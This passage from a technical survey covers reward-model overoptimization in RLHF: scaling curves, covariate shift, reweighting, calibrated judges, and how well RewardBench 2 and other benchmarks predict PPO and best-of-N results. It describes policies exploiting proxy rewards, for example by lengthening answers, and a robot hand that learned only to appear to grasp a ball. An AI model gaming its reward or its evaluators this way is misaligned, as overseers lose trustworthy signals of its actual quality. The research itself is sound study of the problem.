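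Larger proxy reward models withstood more optimization. In the PPO runs, $\alpha$ stayed practically the same across proxy sizes while $\beta$ shrank as the proxies grew, so gold reward began to decline later. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

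Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold-standard reward a policy reached at a given KL distance from its starting point. The penalty made a run settle earlier on the same curve of reward against distance, much as stopping the run early would. They caution that this result may depend on their PPO settings.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so it has no proxy scores to exploit in the usual sense. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) nevertheless reports the same rise and fall in DPO training, with win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N curve. The evidence for a peak is therefore stronger than the evidence for either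 exact formula.

### How far a given amount of data can carry a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule linking the curve to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the gold reward of every possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ such draws is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, they cannot raise the gold reward by much more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$. A policy limited to a KL of $K$ can raise it by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The smaller limit applies, so there is no benefit in letting the KL grow faster than $\log M$. Multiplying the data by 500 adds about 6.2 to the useful KL.

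To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that the formula explains) of 0.992 for the smallest proxy under best-of-N. Growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly, at 0.571, but $\log M$ reached 0.990, so that proxy's results hardly distinguish the two logarithmic forms. The researchers only selected and reweighted answers sampled from a fixed model, without using human labels or training a policy. Their practical conclusion, that adding comparisons of the same kind brings diminishing returns, still agrees with the theory and the earlier curves.

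### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy, the simplest explanation, accounts for only part of the curve. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting answers for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happens to raise the score. If the two have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but doesn't fall. A fall requires the relation between the two rewards to change as the answers change, and Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to this.

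*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the change as covariate shift, the statistical term for fitting a model to one range of inputs and applying it to another. For example, suppose the true quality of an answer is $4L-L^2$, where $L$ is its length in hundreds of words, so that quality peaks at 200 words. The first policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words, and the reward model can only represent a straight line. The best line through those answers has a slope of +2, which correctly favors longer answers in that range. Training then moves the policy to answers of 250 to 350 words, where the best line has a slope of −2. The old reward model still scores longer answers higher, even though extra words now lower quality.

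Collecting a million more short answers would only pin down the slope of +2 more exactly. Ackermann and colleagues make the same point in general. Write $\ell(\theta)$ for the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$, $\pi_1$ for the policy that wrote the labelled answers and $\pi_i$ for the policy after some training. The two best fits are

$$\theta_1=\arg\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[\ell(\theta)],\qquad \theta_i=\arg\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[\ell(\theta)].$$

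More labels bring the fitted reward model closer to $\theta_1$, but the next policy update needs $\theta_i$, so after the first update the gradient is generally biased, even with unlimited data. This assumes that no parameter setting reproduces human preferences exactly. A flexible enough reward model trained on examples of every kind of answer would avoid the bias, but real preference data never covers every kind.

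### Reweighting the old comparisons

The standard statistical remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to the old examples that resemble the new ones. For a preference pair the weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}.$$

The method of Ackermann and colleagues trains a policy on about 100,000 samples, then refits the reward model to the original pairs, without new labels. It weights each pair by how likely the current policy is to write the two answers, relative to the first policy. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the chosen answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times. The method then resets the value model and continues training, with the KL penalty now measuring distance from the latest policy instead of the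 first.

On the Reddit summaries, three such stages raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. The win rate of a different model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about three points. These tests used a reward model as the gold standard. A run that used GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge instead gave a similar improvement, from 57.0% to 70.4%.

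It is unclear how much of this gain came from the reweighting. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Moving the reference point therefore accounted for most of the two-stage gain. Lowering the KL coefficient in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method did.

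The weights are part of the reason, because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, so small differences multiply. If the current policy assigns each of 50 tokens a 5% higher probability, the probability ratio for that answer is about 11, and for a pair of such answers it is about 131. A few pairs would dominate the fit. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 131 into 1.005. The refitted reward model was therefore close to an unweighted one, and the theoretical guarantee of a consistent estimate no longer applied.

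Refitting also takes computation, and the method requires the first policy's probability for every labelled answer, which developers lack when their pairs come from other people's models. Weighting can't make up for missing kinds of answers either. If no labelled answer in the length example had been close to 300 words, no weighting would have revealed that quality falls there.

### Accuracy on current answers

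Few experiments check the reward model's accuracy directly during training. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) did so by sampling pairs of answers from the policy at successive points and counting how often a fixed reward model agreed with the gold reward. Most of the tasks were synthetic, so that a program could compute the gold reward. In one, the policy had to fit as many words as possible from a list of 30 into a short text. In another, it had to work out an arithmetic expression step by step.

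Although the reward model had learned from 50,000 comparisons, its accuracy on most tasks fell as the language model trained, at some points to nearly the 50% expected from guessing. The drop was especially large on the word-list and arithmetic tasks. These runs used small language models and a DPO loss on freshly sampled pairs, so they provide no evidence specific to PPO, but the answers the reward model scored shifted during training as they do in PPO.

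A falling accuracy can have a second cause, however. As a policy improves, its answers to a prompt may become more alike, and pairs with nearly equal gold rewards are harder to order. The same reward model could then score lower without having become any worse at judging a given difference in quality. Testing it at each point on pairs with the same gold gap would separate the two effects. (How widely the scores spread over those answers matters for training as well, apart from accuracy.)

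*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes edits, such as a light rewording, that keep the substance of both answers in a pair but reverse which one a reward model prefers. The models that failed included two from the Skywork series that rank near the top of public benchmarks. The researchers started with pairs that each model had judged correctly and searched for edits that caused a reversal, so their results show that such reversals exist but not how common they are in ordinary text.

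Rare reversals may still matter in reinforcement learning because training searches for answers that score highly. If a phrase raises the score without improving the answer, the update makes the policy more likely to use it. A benchmark of ordinary answers could contain almost no examples of that phrase.

### A judge that stayed calibrated

Scores do not always deteriorate. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, found that a reward stayed fairly steady through a complete training run on mathematics problems. Their judge, a language model with about 26 billion parameters, reads a solution and gives a probability that the final answer is correct, which serves as the reward. They adjusted two calibration parameters on 1,024 labelled solutions by other models and then froze the judge. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on the judge's scores for 100 steps of GRPO,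 and checked the 25,600 solutions it wrote against an answer key without using it in the reward.

A judge is well calibrated if about 80% of the solutions it scores at 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other scores. The usual measure of calibration error sorts the solutions into ten groups by score and averages the gaps between each group's mean score and success rate, weighted by group size. Over the whole run, the judge's error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same language model whose probability came from its next-token prediction. The average reward stayed four to six percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy didn't learn to inflate its scores.

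The policy also improved. Its accuracy on a standard set of 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly matching the 76.9% reached with the answer key as the reward. A run with random rewards reached 72.8%. The company that built the judge conducted the study and did only one run per reward, and 100 steps may be too few for a policy to find the judge's weak points. Still, the study measured the policy's own answers directly, and the result contradicts any claim that a learned reward must soon become unreliable.

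The same judge did worse on a harder set of problems, which the starting policy mostly failed. Its mean score there was 0.28, although only 17% of the solutions were correct. It still ranked correct solutions above wrong ones well, so the error was mainly in its probabilities. A change in the share of correct solutions is enough to cause this. Suppose the judge's scores depend on a feature that is four times as common in correct solutions as in wrong ones. If half of all solutions are correct, a solution with that feature is correct 80% of the time. If only 17% are correct, that figure drops to 45%. A judge calibrated on the first set would therefore be overconfident on the second, even though the feature is still four times as common in correct solutions.

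Agnihotri and Kapoor could detect the problem because they had an answer key and could mark every solution with almost no effort. The nervous speaker's request has no answer key. A developer could instead collect votes from new annotators and check whether the reward model still predicts them, but this is slow, and label noise makes any decline look smaller than it is. If the votes are as noisy as in the earlier example ($q=0.75$, independent errors), the developer needs about 750 new pairs at each of the two points in training to separate a true accuracy of 0.80 from one of 0.70 by two standard errors.

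### What fresh labels add

Unlabelled samples of the new answers cost much less than labelled ones, and sometimes they are enough. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) train a reward model on labelled examples of one kind and also train it to represent unlabelled examples of another kind in the same way. They prove that, for a reward model whose scores change smoothly, the error on the unlabelled kind is at most the error on the labelled kind plus a term proportional to the distance between the two kinds. With labels only in English, their method reached an accuracy of 0.68 on legal questions in Korean, compared with 0.69 for a reward model trained on Korean labels.

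A change in the task itself was harder to correct for. When Wu and Choudhury moved from short arguments to long student essays, the rank correlation between the reward model's scores and human grades was 0.508 without their method and 0.556 with it. Training on graded essays gave 0.855. Apparently, a model can't learn what makes a long essay good from short arguments and ungraded essays. A reward model may face a similar problem when a policy's answers grow longer and more elaborate during training.

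Fresh labels on the policy's current answers can help a reward model stay accurate as those answers change. In their synthetic tasks, Singhal and colleagues started with 1,600 comparisons and added between 1,000 and 4,000 during training, updating the reward model with each batch. Its accuracy on current answers stayed above chance and sometimes rose, although it had far fewer labels than the fixed model, which had 50,000. In a more realistic chat setting, with another reward model as the gold standard, the updated model's advantage over the fixed one appeared earlier in training but was smaller.

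The curve of Gao and colleagues gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Suppose a developer divides a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and relabels before each. If every round follows the same curve from its own starting point, the rounds add up to

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, one round peaks at 1.36 when $d=2.72$. Four rounds over the same total distance would reach 3.24. That figure is probably too high, since it assumes that later rounds are as productive as the first and that the distances simply add up. Gao and colleagues derived the formula without testing it, and they expect it to fail for very short rounds. Even if the formula holds, relabelling does not reduce the loss from random noise in the reward model, because that loss is part of $\alpha$.

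Fresh labels also go out of date, because a reward model fitted to the current policy's answers is used to train the next policy, whose answers again lie partly outside the labelled range. New labels are still subject to the labellers' errors of judgement. In the gold-model experiments the labels were correct by definition, so the curves don't include any gap between what labellers choose and what the developer wants. Gao and colleagues recall an earlier case in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The feedback concerned the hand's current behaviour, but people who can't tell a real grasp from an apparent one will keep rewarding both, however often they are asked.

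## Benchmark scores compared with the policies trained on them

Collecting fresh labels throughout a training run is expensive, so developers usually have to choose a reward model before the run starts, and a public benchmark score is the easiest guide. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the first such benchmark, *RewardBench*, in March 2024. It contained pairs of answers in four categories (chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning), and a reward model got a pair right if it scored the better answer higher. The prompts came from tests that developers also use on finished language models. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues took most prompts from unreleased conversations with real users, and the leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first benchmark. Malik and colleagues also checked whether the new scores predict the results of using a reward model for best-of-N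 sampling or PPO.

### Six domains and one right answer in four

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, with answers from 20 language models and a few human writers.

| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain errors, some inserted on request |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Break the rule |
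| Mathematics | 183 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that it should decline | Comply |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Any incorrect answer |

The checks on the labels varied by domain. Two language models had to agree on which answers were factually accurate, a program tested the precise instructions, and the researchers reviewed every mathematics and safety prompt by hand. For each precise-instruction prompt, one language model wrote all four answers, which keeps their general quality similar. Otherwise a reward model might have to compare a poor answer that follows the instruction with a good one that doesn't, and it isn't obvious which should score higher.

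Outside the Ties domain, the reward model succeeds on a prompt only if it scores the right answer above all three wrong ones. If it won each comparison 80% of the time and the three results were independent, it would succeed on 51% of prompts. The actual drop from 80% is smaller because all three comparisons involve the same right answer and tend to succeed or fail together. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so prompts in smaller domains count more. A precise-instruction prompt counts about three times as much as a Focus prompt.

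The rainbow question belongs to the Ties domain, whose score has two parts. The first requires every right answer to score higher than every wrong one. The second requires the margin between the lowest-scored right answer and the highest-scored wrong one to exceed the spread among the right answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.6 and "violet" 1.5, while its highest score for a wrong answer is 0.7, for "brown". It satisfies both parts, with a margin of 0.8 and a spread of 0.5. If "violet" fell to 1.0, the margin would be 0.3 and the spread 1.0, so the model would fail the second part. A policy would then gain more reward by switching from "violet" to "red" than by switching from "brown" to "violet", so training would put more pressure on it to stop varying its right answers than to avoid wrong ones.

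Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the published results with 84.1. It scores above 96 on Safety and Focus but only 66.3 on precise instructions. A Stanford database entry for the benchmark of Malik and colleagues lists 188 models and does not mark the benchmark as saturated. In October 2026, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* reported that a new reward model scored 55.0 on precise instructions, against 41.9 for the best of the models chosen for comparison. The new model's score is still below the Skywork model's.

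### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

For the first validation, Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open language model trained only to imitate example answers. The prompts came from seven tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. For each of 113 reward models, they kept the answer the model scored highest and recorded how well that answer did on the test. The reward models' average results correlated with their benchmark scores at 0.87. Of the benchmark's domains, factuality best predicted results overall, and mathematics was especially predictive of results in mathematics and coding.

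The weak language model contributed to this figure. The researchers also tried stronger ones, but too many of their 16 answers were correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked. Even the results on different tests stopped correlating with each other. A weak generator is sensible for comparing reward models, but a developer who applies best-of-N to a strong model can expect a smaller benefit from a higher benchmark score. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert, one of the benchmark's creators, recommends the benchmark for this kind of selection and for filtering data.

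### Seventeen PPO runs

For the second validation, Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO on 17 of their own reward models and averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The starting model averaged 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The best-of-16 results in the last column come from a different set of tests, so they can't be compared directly with the PPO results.

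| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Result after PPO | Best-of-16 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Matched, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Built on a different model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |

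In the first row, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points and PPO results by only 1.2. The best policy of all, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored just 55.5 on the benchmark. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave the best results in best-of-16 but some of the worst in PPO, where one of them barely improved on the starting model.

The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result across all 17 runs is about 0.7, which conceals this pattern. Without the three reward models trained on flipped labels, it is about −0.7. Reward models that were too poor to train on had low scores, but among the rest a higher score tended to go with a worse policy, because the mismatched models had high scores. Other benchmarks would not have helped, since the 17 reward models' scores on four others correlated at between 0.89 and 0.97 with their scores on *RewardBench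 2*.

Each PPO score also comes from the best checkpoint found across several training settings. Suppose reward model A leads to scores of 60, 59 and 58 under three settings, while B leads to 61, 54 and 47. Reporting the best score puts B ahead, although A is the safer choice for a developer who can train only once. The best score also tends to rise with the number of attempts. If scores vary between attempts with a standard deviation of one point, the best of two is on average 0.56 points above the mean and the best of eight is 1.42 points above it. That 0.86-point difference is most of the range across the nine matched reward models, so their order is weak evidence of which is better. The gap between matched and mismatched models is several points, which is harder to explain by the number of attempts.

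### What counts as a mismatch

The researchers conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They reran the mismatched models with a KL coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained. The lineages are close, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training.

It is uncertain why this matters so much, but one possible reason is that reward models favor text from models in their own family. Malik and colleagues ranked the answers of eight language models to 977 prompts, using reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Each group of reward models ranked its own family's answers somewhat higher than the other groups did, regardless of which preference data they were trained on. A Llama-based reward model might therefore reward the Tulu policy for sounding like Llama. However,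 the preference was slight, and the experiment doesn't connect it to the PPO results.

All the runs started from the same policy, so they can't rule out that Llama-based reward models are worse for PPO whatever the policy. Training a Llama policy on both kinds of reward model would test this. If shared lineage matters, the Llama-based reward models should do better with that policy. The spread of a reward model's scores over the policy's answers could also affect the results, separately from accuracy.

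### Accuracy when the reward models differ only in their labels

In an earlier experiment, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) avoided any mismatch by starting every reward model and policy from the same language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. For *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, they trained ten reward models on one preference dataset, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs of gold reward and proxy from ten sets of trained policies.

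To compare results across gold rewards with different scales, they defined the normalised drop ratio. If $J(\pi)$ is the average gold reward of a policy's answers, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{NDR}=\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and the other two result from optimising against the proxy and the gold reward with identical settings. If the gold reward starts at 2.0 and reaches 5.0 when used directly but 4.1 through the proxy, the ratio is $2.1/3.0=0.7$. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A value of 1 means that using the proxy cost nothing, and a negative one means that training made the policy worse.

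The rank correlation between accuracy on the original *RewardBench* and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Even so, reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different ratios. Wen and colleagues expected the weaker correlation for PPO because best-of-N is more stable and makes more limited changes.

How much should accuracy predict under ideal conditions? Wen and colleagues consider the simple case of normally distributed rewards with independent noise. They solve the resulting equations numerically, but there is also a simple formula. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards, then

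$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}.$$

In this model, the expected drop ratio of best-of-N is exactly $\rho$ for every $N$, because selecting on the proxy gives a fraction $\rho$ of the gain from selecting on the gold reward. Each extra point of proxy reward brings $\rho^2$ points of gold reward.

| Accuracy | Gold reward per extra point of proxy reward | Drop ratio for best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
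| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Wen and colleagues found outliers that didn't behave like this, so accuracy isn't all a developer needs to know for best-of-N. When the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold reward hardly fell as $N$ grew. When it was trained with 15% of the labels flipped, the gold reward declined for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. Independent noise can't fully explain these results or those of Gao and colleagues.

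Giving the reward model more answers per prompt made its accuracy a slightly better predictor of the PPO results. Two answers allow one comparison and five allow ten, covering small differences in quality as well as large ones. With five answers, the correlation between accuracy and the PPO results rose from 0.64 to 0.67, and another measure of rank agreement reached 0.69. The advantage usually persisted when the total number of answers stayed the same, since 20 answers give ten comparisons as ten pairs but 40 as four groups of five. Those comparisons require human judgements, however, and when the researchers fixed the number of simulated judgements instead, extra answers per prompt did not significantly improve the predictions for PPO.

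The quality of the compared answers also mattered. The most informative pairs for PPO had a highly ranked answer and a middling one, while those for best-of-N had a middling answer and a poor one. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model spends more of the run scoring good answers. Taking the test answers from the policy's own starting model gave no consistent improvement.

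These results probably overstate how useful accuracy is in practice. Randomly flipped labels produce scattered errors, while a commercial or open reward model may have learned to give long answers consistently higher scores. The reward models also shared their starting point and prompts, the two factors that mattered most in the runs of Malik and colleagues.

### Human votes on the trained models

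Both studies scored their policies automatically, whereas in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), people judged the results. The paper used each of nine well-known reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The language model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The reward model's top choice became the "chosen" answer, and one at a random rank became the "rejected" answer, with the same random rank for every reward model. DPO then trained a separate policy on each reward model's pairs.

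The policies were tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote. Each model gets an Arena score, which works like a chess rating. Over six days in September 2024, users cast 12,190 votes on these policies and three unmodified models.

| Reward model used in training | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
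| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (starting model) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models, including the largest at 340 billion parameters, did not improve the policies trained on them. The best policy would beat the worst in about 56% of votes, and each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so neighbours in the table are practically tied. The ranking also doesn't follow a simple rule about base models, since the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model did better than a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1.

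Frick and colleagues then checked which measures of a reward model would have predicted the votes. The best predictor was accuracy on individual human preferences, taken from about 16,000 earlier Arena comparisons. How accurately the reward model ranked 20 language models had almost no predictive value. As with Jha's two pools of annotators, rankings can match even when many individual verdicts differ, and DPO learns from the individual verdicts.

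A reward model's accuracy in its worst category of prompts predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of about 0.80. The researchers suggest that the policy can exploit any weak area during training. Accuracy on questions with an answer key predicted the votes less well, and scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated negatively with them.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only nine policies. The study's headline correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many combinations of measures and categories on the same nine results, which makes high correlations more likely to appear by chance. The negative result for *RewardBench* is also uncertain, because they had picked reward models that already did well on it, and a correlation among models with nearly equal scores can easily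 change sign.

The experiment is also weak evidence about PPO, because each reward model judged a fixed set of answers once, before training, so the policy could not find new answers that the reward model overrated. Picking the top answer out of 16 is close to best-of-N, where accuracy predicts performance well. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model. When Malik and colleagues tested their 17 reward models on this human preference data, the three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct again scored near the top and again gave poor PPO results.

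### Designing a test around overoptimisation

If accuracy on ordinary pairs predicts too little, a benchmark might use better pairs. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for them in mathematics, where an answer key removes any dispute about the labels. They took 14 open reward models and measured how badly each one misled best-of-N sampling. If $f(d)$ is the curve of gold reward against distance from the starting policy and $g(d)$ the curve of proxy reward, the degree of overoptimisation is

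$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^{k}|f(d)-g(d)|\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int_0^{k} f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d},$$

where $k$ is the distance reached with 1,024 candidates, about 2.44. For example, if the gold curve is $d-0.25d^2$ and the proxy curve $d-0.1d^2$, then $\gamma$ is 0.41. A perfect proxy has a $\gamma$ of zero.

This measure explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results, but computing it for one reward model takes over 500,000 sampled answers. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for the closest match among 16 test designs that need fewer answers. The table lists five of them with $r^2$, the share of variation in $\gamma$ that the test score explains for one of their two policies.

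| Right answers | Wrong answers | Scoring | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, by a human | One, by GPT-4 before RLHF | Pair | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by GPT-4 before RLHF | Pair | 0.18 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by a random model | Pair | 0.82 |
| Three, by random models | Three, by random models | All right above all wrong | 0.94 |
| Three, by random models | Three, by random models | Average over nine pairs | 0.89 |

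The first row is the mathematics part of the original *RewardBench*. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens and its step-by-step solutions averaged 407, so a reward model could pass by favouring shorter answers without checking the mathematics. Good tests used several right and several wrong answers, similar in style and drawn from a variety of models. Rewording a single answer in three styles did not give enough variety. *RewardBench 2* has most of these features, with three wrong answers and a pool of 20 language models.

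However, the design closest to $\gamma$ did not predict PPO results best. The best designs explained over 83% of the variation in those results, while one that tracked $\gamma$ more closely explained 74%. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Since $\gamma$ comes from best-of-N, a test fitted tightly to $\gamma$ may pick up features specific to best-of-N. The strict rule that every right answer must beat every wrong one suited best-of-N, while the average over pairs did better for PPO. With only 14 reward models, the difference between 83% and 74% could also be due to chance.

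Newer results are less encouraging for tasks without an answer key. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict the preferences of individual users. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the ranking of the policies trained on them with PPO, compared with only 0.03 and 0.14 for two older datasets. *R-Align* (2026) also found that accuracy on three benchmarks, including *RewardBench 2*, only weakly predicted the results of training with generative reward models.

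### A bad reward model or a bad training run

Instead of relying on a benchmark, which takes less compute but predicts training results poorly, developers can train a policy on each candidate reward model and compare the results. This measures the reward model and the training run together. A policy may turn out badly because the reward model scored answers wrongly, or because the learning rate was too high, the KL coefficient unsuitable or the value model slow to learn. Wen and colleagues point out that developers can't tell which of these happened from the final policy alone.

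Recording both the proxy and gold rewards during the run helps to some extent in explaining a poor policy. If the proxy reward never rises, the policy has not learned to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so errors in those scores have had little chance to do harm. The cause may be the training settings, or the reward model's scores may be too close together to guide the policy. If the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls, the reward model is overrating some of the new answers. The way the run was conducted is still part of the cause, since stopping earlier or using a stronger KL penalty might have left the policy near its peak gold reward.

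A cleaner comparison would train several policies on each reward model, with the same settings and different random seeds, and report the average and the spread. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of one point, detecting a true one-point difference between two reward models at two standard errors takes eight runs for each. For the nine matched reward models of Malik and colleagues, that would mean 72 PPO runs under a single setting. Which reward model is best could still depend on the setting.

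*PoEM* (2026) gives some idea of how much a repeated run can vary. It combines policies already trained on other reward models to predict the policy that reinforcement learning on a new one would produce. The target was a policy trained on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on *RewardBench 2*. On 325 of 347 prompts, the prediction was closer to that policy than a second training run on the same reward model was.

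The prediction combined two policies trained on smaller Skywork reward models, whose benchmark scores are about nine points lower than the larger model's. Each policy also earned the larger model's reward on its own. This agrees with the plateau in the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, although here a reward model judged the answers, and it had learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones.

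### Necessary but not sufficient

Malik and colleagues accept most of this, describing accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good training. Their reward models trained on flipped labels support the claim that it is necessary. Training with the one that scored 6.1 on the benchmark lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0, and training with the one that scored 22.1 left it where it started. Ruling out such models takes about eight minutes of computation for a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model, far less than a PPO run. But a developer choosing among today's leading models is comparing scores well above that range, where the benchmark stopped predicting PPO results.

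For PPO, they advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own starting model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model. Their results support matching the starting model and prompts, but give less reason to copy the recipe with the highest score, since higher scores did not lead to better policies among the nine matched reward models. Retraining also requires suitable preference data, which not every team has.

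In recent training recipes, developers rely on trial runs as well as benchmark scores. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of several sizes by training policies on them. The policy trained on a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much steadier and the policy got the best results on ArenaHard, a test of difficult chat requests scored with a correction for style. Reward models with higher *RewardBench* scores did not always produce better policies, and the paper attributes more of the difference to how easily the policy could exploit each reward model.

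In September 2026, Chang, Cheng and colleagues published Amazon's recipe for training GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open language model with 106 billion parameters, in *Rufus-Air*. For the last of the recipe's eight stages, they used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, mainly because it is open and lets others reproduce the work. It wasn't the top scorer even within its own series. On *RewardBench 2* it scores 78.4 against the leader's 84.1, and on RM-Bench, a benchmark with variations in style, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists it at 82.6 against 92.8.

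Its base model, Qwen, is also unrelated to the GLM policy, so the lineage rule would predict a poor result. Yet the stage raised the win rate on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 83.1% to 89.1% and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Scores on the other tests that Chang and colleagues monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. A mismatched reward model can evidently still be useful, but without a GLM-based one for comparison, we can't tell whether a matched one would have done better. Unlike the runs of Malik and colleagues, this one also used GRPO and penalized long answers.

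Choosing the prompts took more experimentation. Chang and colleagues used the Skywork reward model to score the labelled answers in three public preference datasets. The average gap between chosen and rejected answers was largest for HelpSteer3, at 6.7 points, compared with 5.0 for a set of Arena conversations and 4.2 for HH-RLHF, an older collection of short exchanges. But in training, the reward on HelpSteer3 prompts rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, and the team chose HH-RLHF after filtering out defective examples.

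They blame the reward model, which they say could not reliably score HelpSteer3's more complex requests. This is plausible because the policy's own answers may have been harder to judge than the labelled pairs. But the reward could also have risen slowly because the settings suited those prompts poorly, and we can't distinguish the two explanations with one trial per dataset.

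## An accurate reward model that trains a policy slowly

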